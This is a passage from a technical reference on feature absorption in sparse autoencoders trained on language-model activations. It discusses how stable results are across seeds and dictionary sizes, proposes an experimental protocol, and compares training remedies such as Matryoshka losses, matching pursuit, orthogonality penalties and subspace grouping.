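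The encoder may be partly responsible for the low overlap, since it computes each code in a single step. Nelson and colleagues replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds atoms one at a time to reduce the remaining error. The overlap was then 0.35, so a better search for codes did not make the runs agree. Allowing negative activations in the SAE raised the overlap to 0.63. When they also added a penalty for badly conditioned sets of atoms and a five-step encoder, reconstruction improved but the overlap was only 0.38. They take this as a sign that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation rather than an encoder too simple to compute good codes. On artificial data with independently drawn atoms, the same version gave almost perfect agreement.

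### Why unstable latents need not mean unstable absorption

Matching latents by cosine can miss absorption almost entirely. The decoder column of the "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. Suppose another seed produces the same latent without that component. The cosine between the two columns would be

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.12^2} \approx 0.993,$$

so any of these studies would count them as the same latent, although only one of them has absorbed the parent.

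Comparing encoders as well would hardly help. On an input that combines the "starts with S" direction and the rest of "short" in the same proportions, the parent's encoder row needs only a small negative component along the rest to keep the parent inactive. That row would have a cosine of about 0.993 with a row that ignores "short". Even when the parent and child have equal strength, the merged and separate atoms for the child have a cosine of 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. Two runs could therefore be judged nearly identical even if only one of them absorbs features.

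Runs can also disagree when absorption is impossible. In one artificial data set, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features with no hierarchy among them. The learned directions matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The SAE had twice as many latents as features, so several latents could match the same feature well, and different runs learned different sets. On real text, two runs may also differ because each has enough latents for only some of the rare words, whether or not the parent features of those words are absorbed.

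One could compare the effects of latents instead of their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports how often the effect of zeroing a latent carries over to all four other seeds. In three settings, which included image models, this happened for 50, 211 and 368 out of 640 sampled latents. This range suggests that agreement in one model poorly predicts agreement in another. A test of absorption would also have to check whether zeroing the "short" latent removes the first letter.

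Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that are unstable across seeds tend to respond to spelling, capitalisation and punctuation. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. Latents for first letters could therefore vary more than most, or they could be common enough to appear in every run, so it is worth testing them across seeds.

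### SAEs of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with different numbers of latents. They define canonical units as a unique and complete set of features, none of which can be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and about 98,000 latents, and used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

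Stitching compares two SAEs of different sizes by inserting latents from the larger one into the smaller one. If a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has one for "make sure", but the closest latents in the SAE with 768 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it, so the smaller SAE is incomplete. If a latent makes reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE counts it twice. Replacing the smaller SAE's counterparts with such latents lowered the average number of active latents, because the larger SAE represents the same information more sparsely.

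Some of the replacement latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, which suggests that they are combinations. To decompose such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* on the decoder columns of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 columns. It split the "Einstein" latent into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital "E". One piece of a "rugby" latent was for words that start with "R".

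The "Einstein" column looks much like a merged atom, since it contains a first-letter direction along with more specific ones. But Leask and colleagues did not check whether this SAE has a general latent for "starts with E", or whether such a latent fails to activate on "Einstein". Combined columns can also arise without a hierarchy, because the sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents a frequent combination such as "blue square".

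The pieces also depend on the size of the meta-SAE, which explained only 55% of the variance in the columns. If it had 49,152 latents, it could copy every column and reconstruct "Einstein" perfectly with one active latent. The split into "scientist" and "starts with E" therefore shows that a smaller dictionary can describe "Einstein" reasonably well, but not that the language model builds "Einstein" from these parts.

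Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives canonical units, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. The "Lily" example showed how a wider SAE can gain a specific latent and lose coverage of the general one. These findings undermine the idea that adding latents will eventually produce the correct division between parent and child. They don't show that the division is undetermined at any given size, because each size is a different optimisation problem and the penalty could give each one a unique solution.

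Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute the pessimistic view of increasing SAE size. They trained SAEs with 512 to about 131,000 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs of roughly 4,000 latents had matches at every larger size. They also tested three hierarchies (prefixes, places and species). At every level, recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some parent features became harder to find as the SAE grew, then easier again.

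If this holds for the token-level activations of language models, absorption may be worst at intermediate sizes. That pattern would not contradict the penalty explanation, because Peng and colleagues stress that the number of active latents has to suit the data, and TopK no longer rewards absorption when it allows enough active latents. But good recovery does not guarantee separate atoms. One of their two criteria is whether a latent fires on the right inputs, and a "short" latent that has absorbed its parent can still fire on exactly the right word.

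### Comparing absorbed tokens across seeds

A brief literature search found no study that compares which tokens show absorption in SAEs trained with different seeds, but existing methods are enough to run one. The protocol here and its numbers are suggestions.

1. Train at least five SAEs per setting on the same activations in the same order, and change only the seed. The Gemma Scope collection can't replace this step, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed.
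2. Compare runs at matched loss. For L1, match both reconstruction error and L0, so that the runs make the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Wang and colleagues used checkpoints with similar loss when they compared SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B.
3. Use the same probes and test tokens for every run. For each SAE, list the letter-token pairs that show full absorption, such as ("S", "short"), and record the graded score of every pair. Work at an early layer, and confirm a sample of the pairs by ablation.
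4. For each pair, note whether each run has a latent for the child at all.
5. Measure how much the lists from two runs overlap, and compare this with the overlap expected by chance.
6. Repeat everything for L1 and TopK at several sparsity levels, including values of $k$ large enough that the SAE has active latents to spare.

#### The chance baseline

An SAE is more likely to learn a separate latent for a common word than for a rare one. Common words will therefore recur in the lists of absorbed pairs even if the seed decides which of them the SAE absorbs. A fair baseline has to allow for this. Divide the pairs into groups by letter and token frequency. If group $g$ has $n_g$ pairs, of which one run absorbs $a_g$ and the other $b_g$, the overlap expected by chance is

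$$\mathbb{E}\,|A \cap B| = \sum_g \frac{a_g\,b_g}{n_g}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one letter has 1,000 pairs and each run absorbs 80 of them. Without frequency groups, we would expect the runs to share 6.4 pairs by chance, an intersection over union of about 0.04. If 60 of each run's 80 pairs are among the 100 most common words, the expected overlap rises to about 36 pairs and the ratio to about 0.29. An observed ratio of 0.30 would then be almost exactly what chance predicts once frequency is taken into account, even though it would look like strong agreement against the simple baseline.

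Measurement error limits how closely the lists from two SAEs can agree. A pair just below the 40% threshold in one run may fall just above it in another, and a small change in F1 can alter which latents count as main latents. Measuring the same SAE twice, with probes trained on different samples of tokens, gives an estimate of this limit. If the two lists from a single SAE overlap by only 0.8, lists from two different SAEs are unlikely to overlap more.

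#### What the outcomes would mean

The most informative pairs are those where both runs have a latent for the child. If both runs absorb nearly all of these pairs, and do so more often under a stronger penalty, the penalty explanation is probably right. If one run absorbs "short" and another keeps it separate at the same loss, the objective does not determine the division. The graded scores can show this even when no pair crosses the threshold, because a pair's score would vary widely from seed to seed.

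Low overlap across all pairs would be ambiguous. For example, a parent might have ten equally common children, while the SAE has room for separate latents for only three of them. By symmetry, all 120 choices of three children give the same loss, and two runs would share only 0.9 children on average. The penalty could still make every run absorb the parent into all three of the children that run represents. The lists would then differ at equal loss, as the open column predicts, even though the penalty caused every case of absorption. Comparing only children with a latent in both runs removes this problem.

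High overlap between runs is also ambiguous, because all the runs use the same optimiser and the same method of choosing starting weights, and these could favour one division even where the loss is the same for both. Restarting training from an edited SAE would test for this. The experimenter would take a trained SAE that has absorbed "short", remove the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent's decoder column, adjust the parent latent's encoder row so that the parent fires on "short" again, and continue training. If the SAE returns to absorption and its loss falls, the objective favours absorption. If the edited SAE and the original both stay as they are, at the same loss, the objective doesn't distinguish between them, and something else about training led to the original division.

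L1 SAEs might agree while TopK SAEs with a large $k$ do not. Each explanation would then be right for a different kind of SAE.

Comparing the loss across seeds would help identify runs that got stuck. If one seed absorbs fewer pairs and reaches a lower loss, the other runs probably stopped too early or settled in a poor solution. If the seeds that absorb less have a higher loss, the objective favours absorption and those runs have not fully reached the solution it favours.

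The effect of co-occurrence is harder to test with spelling, because the word "short" always starts with "S". One can instead edit the activations, removing the probe direction for "starts with S" from some of the "short" examples before training the SAE. The child feature ("short") would then sometimes occur without its parent ("starts with S"). If the sparsity penalty drives absorption, average absorption should fall as the share of edited examples grows. If the original data did not determine how to divide the parent and child between latents, the main change should be closer agreement between the graded scores from different seeds.

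## Changing the training to reduce absorption

Remedies for absorption change the encoder, the loss, or the set of dictionaries that an SAE can learn. A remedy that changes only one of these also tests what causes absorption. Researchers have published absorption scores for only some of the remedies. For the rest, this reference's own calculations on the two-feature example give a rough idea of what to expect.

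### Tying the encoder to the decoder

A tied SAE reuses the decoder columns as encoder rows, $W_{\mathrm{enc}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}$, so the encoder and decoder cannot differ in the way absorption requires. In toy models, tying the weights removed absorption.

The two-feature example shows why. Let the parent's atom lie along $f_1$ and the child's along $f_2 + \delta f_1$, scaled to unit length. On "short", the tied parent latent fires at 1 whatever $\delta$ is, so any parent direction in the child's atom counts twice. The squared error on "short" is

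$$\frac{2\delta^2}{1+\delta^2},$$

which is zero only for separate atoms and reaches 1 at full absorption. Total activation also rises with $\delta$, so an L1 penalty no longer rewards merging.

With tied weights, the data still contain no child feature without its parent, and the loss still has its sparsity term. A hierarchy and a sparsity penalty are therefore not enough to cause absorption; the encoder must also be able to switch off the parent's latent. But tying probably makes reconstruction of real activations worse, because a language model's features overlap and a tied SAE lacks the separate encoder rows that let a latent cancel interference from its neighbours.

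### Nested losses

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, orders its latents and trains several SAEs at once. Bussmann and colleagues choose a list of sizes $\mathcal{M}$, and for each size $m$ in the list, the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}.$$

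The last term is the usual one for reviving dead latents. The smallest SAE has room only for general latents, and a "short" latent later in the order can't contribute to its reconstruction.

Suppose the parent's latent comes first and the child's second. If the parent's latent doesn't fire on "short", the full SAE can still reconstruct the word, but the inner SAE outputs nothing, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Absorption therefore adds one unit of reconstruction error on every child input, whereas it adds none in the ordinary loss. With an L1 penalty at both levels, full absorption has a lower loss than separate atoms only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.63. Chanin and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.00003$ in their toy model of absorption.

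Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on an artificial tree of features. The ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as a latent for female names that had no gaps.

The main test of the Matryoshka SAE used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes starting at 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data in the same order. The Matryoshka SAE needed one main latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

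Since only the loss changed, the loss must control most of the absorption in this SAE. This fits the penalty explanation but does not rule out the other one, because a nested loss would also have produced separate atoms if the ordinary loss had favoured no particular division between parent and child. The drop of two percentage points in explained variance is a small hint that the ordinary loss did favour merging, since otherwise separating the atoms should not have lowered the explained variance. But nesting also restricts the SAE in other ways, which could account for the drop.

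The improvement does not hold for every model. Dalili and Mahdavi trained Matryoshka SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small. At L0s of 60, 120 and 240, these SAEs had mean first-letter absorption scores of 17.9%, 37.5% and 52.1%, which were worse than BatchTopK's 9.1%, 25.3% and 32.4%. On the concept families, the Matryoshka SAE did better than BatchTopK at all three L0s, for example 32.0% against 48.8% at an L0 of 60.

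A possible reason is that nesting protects a parent only if its latent comes in an earlier block than its children's latents. A small dictionary improves its reconstruction most by learning common, strong features. If first letters are weak features in GPT-2 Small, their latents may end up in the same block as the latents for single words, where nothing prevents absorption. One could test this by checking which blocks the latents are in.

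### The opposite fault in narrow dictionaries

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, which have a separate problem that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call *feature hedging*. They show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has no latent to spare for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents of correlated features.

In their simplest experiment, they trained an SAE with one latent on data with a parent feature in 25% of inputs and its child in a fifth of those. The latent learned a direction in which the child's component was about a quarter the size of the parent's. This is the tilt of about 13 degrees calculated earlier for a child without its own latent. The encoder and decoder had the same mixture, whereas absorption affects them differently.

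Reconstruction error causes hedging, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily help. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so including some of the child in the parent's latent never makes that latent fire more often. When the features were only correlated, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the hedging, but 0.001 did not. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent learned a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

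Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in language models. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to one copy, and trained both that copy and an unchanged one on another 250 million. If the old latents had contained pieces of the features that the new ones took over, their decoder columns should have lost those pieces. The researchers therefore measured how far the old columns moved within the span of the new ones, and subtracted the same quantity for random columns. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and even an SAE with 65,536 had some. Choosing a narrower SAE to avoid absorption can therefore make hedging worse.

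The smallest level of the Gemma Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, well inside the range where hedging is severe. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and that adjusting the weight of each level's loss improves the balance between the two without eliminating either.

The two-feature example shows how the balance works. Let the inner loss have weight $w$ relative to the full loss, ignore the sparsity penalty, and let the parent's atom tilt by an angle $t$ towards the child. With the same frequencies as before, the total squared error is lowest when

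$$\tan 2t = \frac{w}{2(1+w)}.$$

The tilt is about 7 degrees when the two losses have equal weight and about 3 degrees when the inner loss has a quarter of the other's weight. But lowering $w$ also reduces the penalty for a silent parent latent in the same proportion, so training discourages absorption less.

#### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. Suppose two perpendicular features occur independently, each on 20% of inputs, and a TopK SAE has a latent for each but $k = 1$. When both features are present, only one latent can fire, and its atom reconstructs more of the input if it tilts towards the other feature. The error is lowest when one atom tilts by about 13 degrees and its latent fires on all inputs with both features, while the other atom stays aligned with its own feature. With $k = 2$, the lowest-error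 solution has no tilt.

This is the fault that *Sparse but Wrong* found in SAEs with a low L0. It is neither absorption nor hedging in the narrow sense, because there is no hierarchy and no shortage of latents. Raising L0 is therefore worth trying before changing the design. Too high an L0 also mixes features, so the right value has to come from measurements on the model in question.

### Choosing atoms one at a time

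An ordinary encoder computes all latent activations at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the whole activation as the residual $r$, and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the atom $d_j$ with the largest inner product with the residual.
2. Add $d_j \cdot r$ to that latent's activation.
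3. Subtract $(d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$ from the residual.

After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just used. An SAE trained this way (an MP-SAE) should suit features whose directions are perpendicular between levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level, a structure Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality.

They tested it on an artificial tree of features with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but distorted the relations between siblings, because its atoms for them had negative overlaps that the true features lacked. Only the MP-SAE recovered both parents and children, and it did so only when siblings were at most moderately similar.

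It is not obvious why matching pursuit should help, since full absorption still lets it reconstruct "short" in one step instead of two. The partly merged dictionaries make the difference. With the child's atom along $f_2 + \delta f_1$, the squared error left after two steps is

$$\left(\frac{\delta(1-\delta)}{1+\delta^2}\right)^2.$$

An ordinary SAE has no such error at any $\delta$. Here the error is zero only at the two ends of the range and peaks at about 0.043 in between, which makes separate atoms a stable solution.

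If the strengths of parent and child vary, a merged atom no longer matches most inputs, and matching pursuit can reconstruct every input exactly in two steps only if the two atoms are perpendicular. The method therefore changes the incentive to merge and also selects a basis, by favouring perpendicular atoms over other pairs that span the same plane. (Orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the chosen atoms at every step, would not have this preference.) The artificial tree was built with perpendicular levels, so its recovery shows that the method works when features at different levels are perpendicular, but not that a language model's features are.

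On four vision models, MP-SAEs explained more variance than the other designs at similar sparsity. However, the encoder is slower because it has to compare the residual with the whole dictionary at every step. Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for studying one kind of structure and state that they do not present it as a superior design. Their main text gives no absorption score for a language model.

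### Building the hierarchy into the architecture

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with separate top-level and low-level latents. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ortho}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}.$$

The middle term pushes the encoder row of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the decoder columns of the others. This is meant to discourage redundant latents, such as several for "dog", and it also reduced the number of dead latents.

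This penalty would not prevent absorption between two top-level latents. In the family that Chanin and colleagues used in their proof, the parent's encoder row is $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the child's decoder column is $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Their inner product is $\delta - \delta = 0$ for any $\delta$, and the child's encoder row is also perpendicular to the parent's decoder column. The penalty is therefore zero for both separate and fully merged atoms. Only the division into two levels could protect against absorption, and it helps only when the parent and child are on different levels.

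In a related design, from *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a latent can be active only when two underlying units are both active. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs of this kind had lower mean and full absorption than the chosen baselines at L0s from 8 to 64. The proposed explanation is that the joint condition limits how a specific latent can take over from a general one, but this is a hypothesis. The design also does not separate the two accounts, because it changes both which codes are possible and which have a low training loss.

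### Pushing the decoder columns apart

Another option is to penalise overlap between atoms directly. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains a TopK SAE with the loss

$$\frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|_2}{\|x\|_2} + \gamma \,\big\|\mathrm{tril}(D^{\top}D)\big\|_F^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty (the paper writes $\lambda$). The second term adds up the squared inner products between decoder columns. In the two-feature example, it contributes $\gamma\delta^2/(1+\delta^2)$. If $k$ is large enough for the reconstruction to be perfect at every $\delta$, this term selects the separate atoms.

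An L1 penalty would still leave a little absorption. When $\delta$ is small, the L1 penalty falls in proportion to $\delta$, but the overlap penalty rises only in proportion to $\delta^2$. If $p_{11}$ is again the share of inputs that contain the child, the best $\delta$ is close to $\lambda p_{11}/2\gamma$, which is small but never zero.

The best-known method of this type is OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025). According to *MetaSAEs* (2026), it splits the decoder into chunks and penalises high cosine similarities between columns within a chunk. This may miss the most important cases of absorption, because the penalty has little effect on pairs with low cosine similarity. In the "short" example, the absorbing latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, but its strong activation compensated for this.

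Two later methods try to be more selective. *MetaSAEs* trains a second, smaller SAE on the decoder columns and penalises any column that this second SAE can rebuild from a few pieces, as in the "Einstein" example. *C²R* (2026) compares latents across many inputs and weights its penalty by the squared cosine between their decoder columns and by the size of their activations. It argues that ordinary sparsity terms cause absorption by treating each input separately. It reports that adding this penalty to OrtSAE improves results further, so the penalty does not simply duplicate OrtSAE.

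All these penalties choose a basis by its geometry, which is sensible if the data do not determine the basis. But the choice is correct only if the model's own features are nearly perpendicular. Directions for dog breeds, for example, probably overlap for good reason. A strong penalty would separate them anyway, and we could not detect the mistake from the activations.

### Fixing some directions in advance

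Tang and colleagues use outside information instead of a general preference. In *feature anchoring*, the user supplies $k$ known directions $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and the loss gains a term that keeps the first $k$ latents close to them:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{anchor}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big( \|e_i - w_i\|^2 + \|d_i - w_i\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder row and decoder column of latent $i$. On real data, each anchor is the normalised average activation of a labelled group of examples.

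On Tang and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 artificial features, anchoring raised the recovery rate for unanchored features from 84.9% to 87.6% with TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% with BatchTopK. For TopK SAEs on the image embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, 30 anchors raised recovery from 0% to 24%. But that test used class averages both as the "true" directions and to make the anchors.

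Neither test measures absorption, but we can work out how an anchor should affect it. A fully absorbed parent has the encoder row $f_1 - f_2$, and anchoring that row to $f_1$ adds a penalty of $\lambda_{\mathrm{anchor}}$. If $\lambda_{\mathrm{anchor}}$ is large, the row can't contain the negative component, and the parent's latent fires on "short" again, as in a tied SAE. Anchoring should therefore protect any parent whose direction is known. But someone who knows the direction already has a probe, so the benefit is having the concept in the same dictionary as features that nobody has labelled.

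Nelson and colleagues also try to narrow the set of solutions, by making different training runs reach similar ones. The four SAEBench measures in their main comparison do not include absorption, and one of their changes could make it worse. Their SAE allows negative activations, so a merged dictionary can reconstruct a child that occurs alone, which removes one reason to keep the atoms separate.

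### Grouping latents into subspaces

If the data determine a shared subspace but not the directions within it, an SAE could learn the subspace and leave the directions open. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) does this. It divides the latents into $K$ groups of $r$ coordinates, keeps the $s$ groups whose coordinates have the largest overall norm, and sets the others to zero. For an activation $h$ with code $a(h)$, the loss is the average over inputs of

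$$\|h - D\,a(h)\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{dim}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|D_k E_k\|_*,$$

where $E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder of group $k$. The last term is a nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. There is no sparsity penalty inside a group.

The main comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 decoder columns in groups of six and an L0 of 120. The CE score measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%.

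| Design | First letters, mean / full absorption | Concept families, mean / full absorption | CE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% / 22.8% | 52.7% / 25.0% | 99.6% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% / 21.4% | 55.2% / 29.6% | 99.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% / 35.0% | 46.4% / 25.2% | 99.6% |
| SASA | 11.3% / 8.7% | 23.9% / 10.9% | 98.7% |

SASA roughly halves absorption on both tests, but it loses 1.3% of the model's performance, compared with 0.4% for TopK. On Mistral-7B, SASA's mean first-letter score was 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for a published SAE. That comparison is much less controlled, because the published SAE had twice as many latents and an L0 of 285 instead of 80.

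#### Removed or hidden

The two tests treat groups differently. The concept-family test scores a SASA group's whole contribution as one unit, but scores each latent of the other SAEs separately. The score would not change if one coordinate of a group took over from another, so for SASA the test can detect absorption only between groups.

Results for different group sizes suggest that this matters a lot. With 12,288 columns and an L0 of 120, Dalili and Mahdavi measured these mean scores:

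| Coordinates per group | First letters | Concept families |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 25.5% |
| 8 | 13.2% | 5.1% |

Larger groups greatly reduced the family score and left the first-letter score almost unchanged, although at an L0 of 240 the family score rose again when groups grew from six to eight coordinates. Families such as months may occupy several dimensions, in which case a large group is the right unit. But a larger group would also lower the score if the family were still split among coordinates within that group. One could separate these two explanations by sorting an ordinary SAE's latents into clusters of six with similar directions and scoring each cluster as a unit.

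The first-letter test is the fairer comparison because it scores single coordinates, even inside groups. On this test, SASA has the lowest full score in eight of the nine combinations of width and L0, but the lowest mean score in only four. For instance, with 49,152 columns and an L0 of 60, SASA's mean score is 15.6% and TopK's is 12.0%.

The way groups switch on and off may explain the gap between the two scores. Individual coordinates aren't switched off within an active group, so a main coordinate is exactly zero only when its whole group is. Unless the test treats negative values as off, the full score can hardly detect one coordinate taking over from another in the same group. The mean score can detect this, and it improves less consistently. Grouping therefore seems to remove some absorption and hide some, but these scores can't show how much of each.

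Other measurements show that the groups contain useful information. A classifier that used at most six decoder columns distinguished the members of a family, such as the days of the week, with 86.2% accuracy for SASA and 68.9% for BatchTopK. In Mistral-7B, removing the subspace of the "months" group lowered the probability of a month as the next word from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing control groups barely changed it. The probability did not fall to near zero, which suggests that the model also has information about the month outside this subspace.

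#### What grouping tests

SASA comes closest to directly testing the shared-subspace explanation, but it changes several things at once. It gives a feature a subspace instead of a line and removes the sparsity penalty among the coordinates of a group, so both explanations predict less absorption. The SASA runs also used normalised inputs and learning-rate warm-up, which the ordinary SAEs did not.

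Even if this method succeeded completely, it would not settle the division between parent and child. Rotating the columns of $D_k$ and undoing the rotation in $E_k$ leaves the product $D_k E_k$, the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace doesn't come with interpretable coordinates. When a parent has many children, as "starts with S" does, a group of six coordinates also can't contain them all, so absorption between groups can continue.

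### Low scores and true features

A low absorption score does not prove that an SAE's features are correct. Costa and colleagues' artificial tree shows this most directly, because the Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption there but its sibling atoms were wrong. The score does not detect hedging either. If a parent's atom is tilted 7 degrees towards the child's direction, it still has a cosine of 0.993 with the parent's true direction, and its latent can fire on every token it should.

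Using the absorption score to judge a training method that chooses a basis is also circular. An overlap penalty pushes the SAE towards the division that lowers the score, so the score will fall whether or not the language model divides the concept that way. Intervening on the model gives better evidence of how it divides the concept. Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma SAEs have some support of a similar kind, because zeroing the latents for one class changed the results of a probe for that class and affected probes for other classes less than in the other SAE designs. This test measures probes rather than the model's own behaviour, but it does not depend on the absorption score.

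*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that the same latents reappear in another run or at another sparsity level. Two Matryoshka SAEs could both have absorption scores of 0.05 and still differ in many of their features.

### Choosing what to do

A linear probe on the activations is a better choice than an SAE for detecting a concept that has labelled examples. The probe avoids absorption because it reads the concept's direction regardless of which latent supplies it. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs did worse than simple probes at detection, even when the probes had very few training examples.

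Using several latents together is a reasonable alternative to a probe when the analysis has to stay inside the SAE, as in tracing a circuit, and the concept has few children. A "weekday" latent and the latents for the seven days may together cover nearly every case. How much of the probe direction the extra latents supply on the missed tokens is a better criterion for choosing them than the gain in F1. For first letters, the extra latents might have to cover thousands of words, so a probe is simpler.

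Removing the probe direction from the whole activation is a safer edit than zeroing the main latent. It is also safer to check afterwards, on individual tokens, that the model's answer changed.

Retraining makes sense when the purpose is to discover concepts without labels, or when many analyses will depend on general latents. It is best to compare existing SAEs at several L0s and widths first, but a lower absorption score alone is not a good reason to switch to a very narrow one. If none is good enough, a Matryoshka SAE has the best evidence on Gemma-2-2B. On a small model such as GPT-2, it helps to train an ordinary SAE as well, since nesting made first-letter absorption worse there. For concepts with many related values, such as months or colours, SASA is worth trying if the user can accept somewhat worse reconstruction and work with a subspace instead of a single direction.

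A comparison of any retrained design needs an ordinary SAE trained on the same data at the same L0, with at least three seeds for each. It should report the mean and full absorption scores and the precision and recall of the main latents. It should also include some concepts other than first letters and check a sample of the improved tokens by ablation. If the parent's latent now fires on "short" but zeroing it doesn't change the model's spelling, the new SAE detects the parent feature better but is no more useful for editing than the old one.
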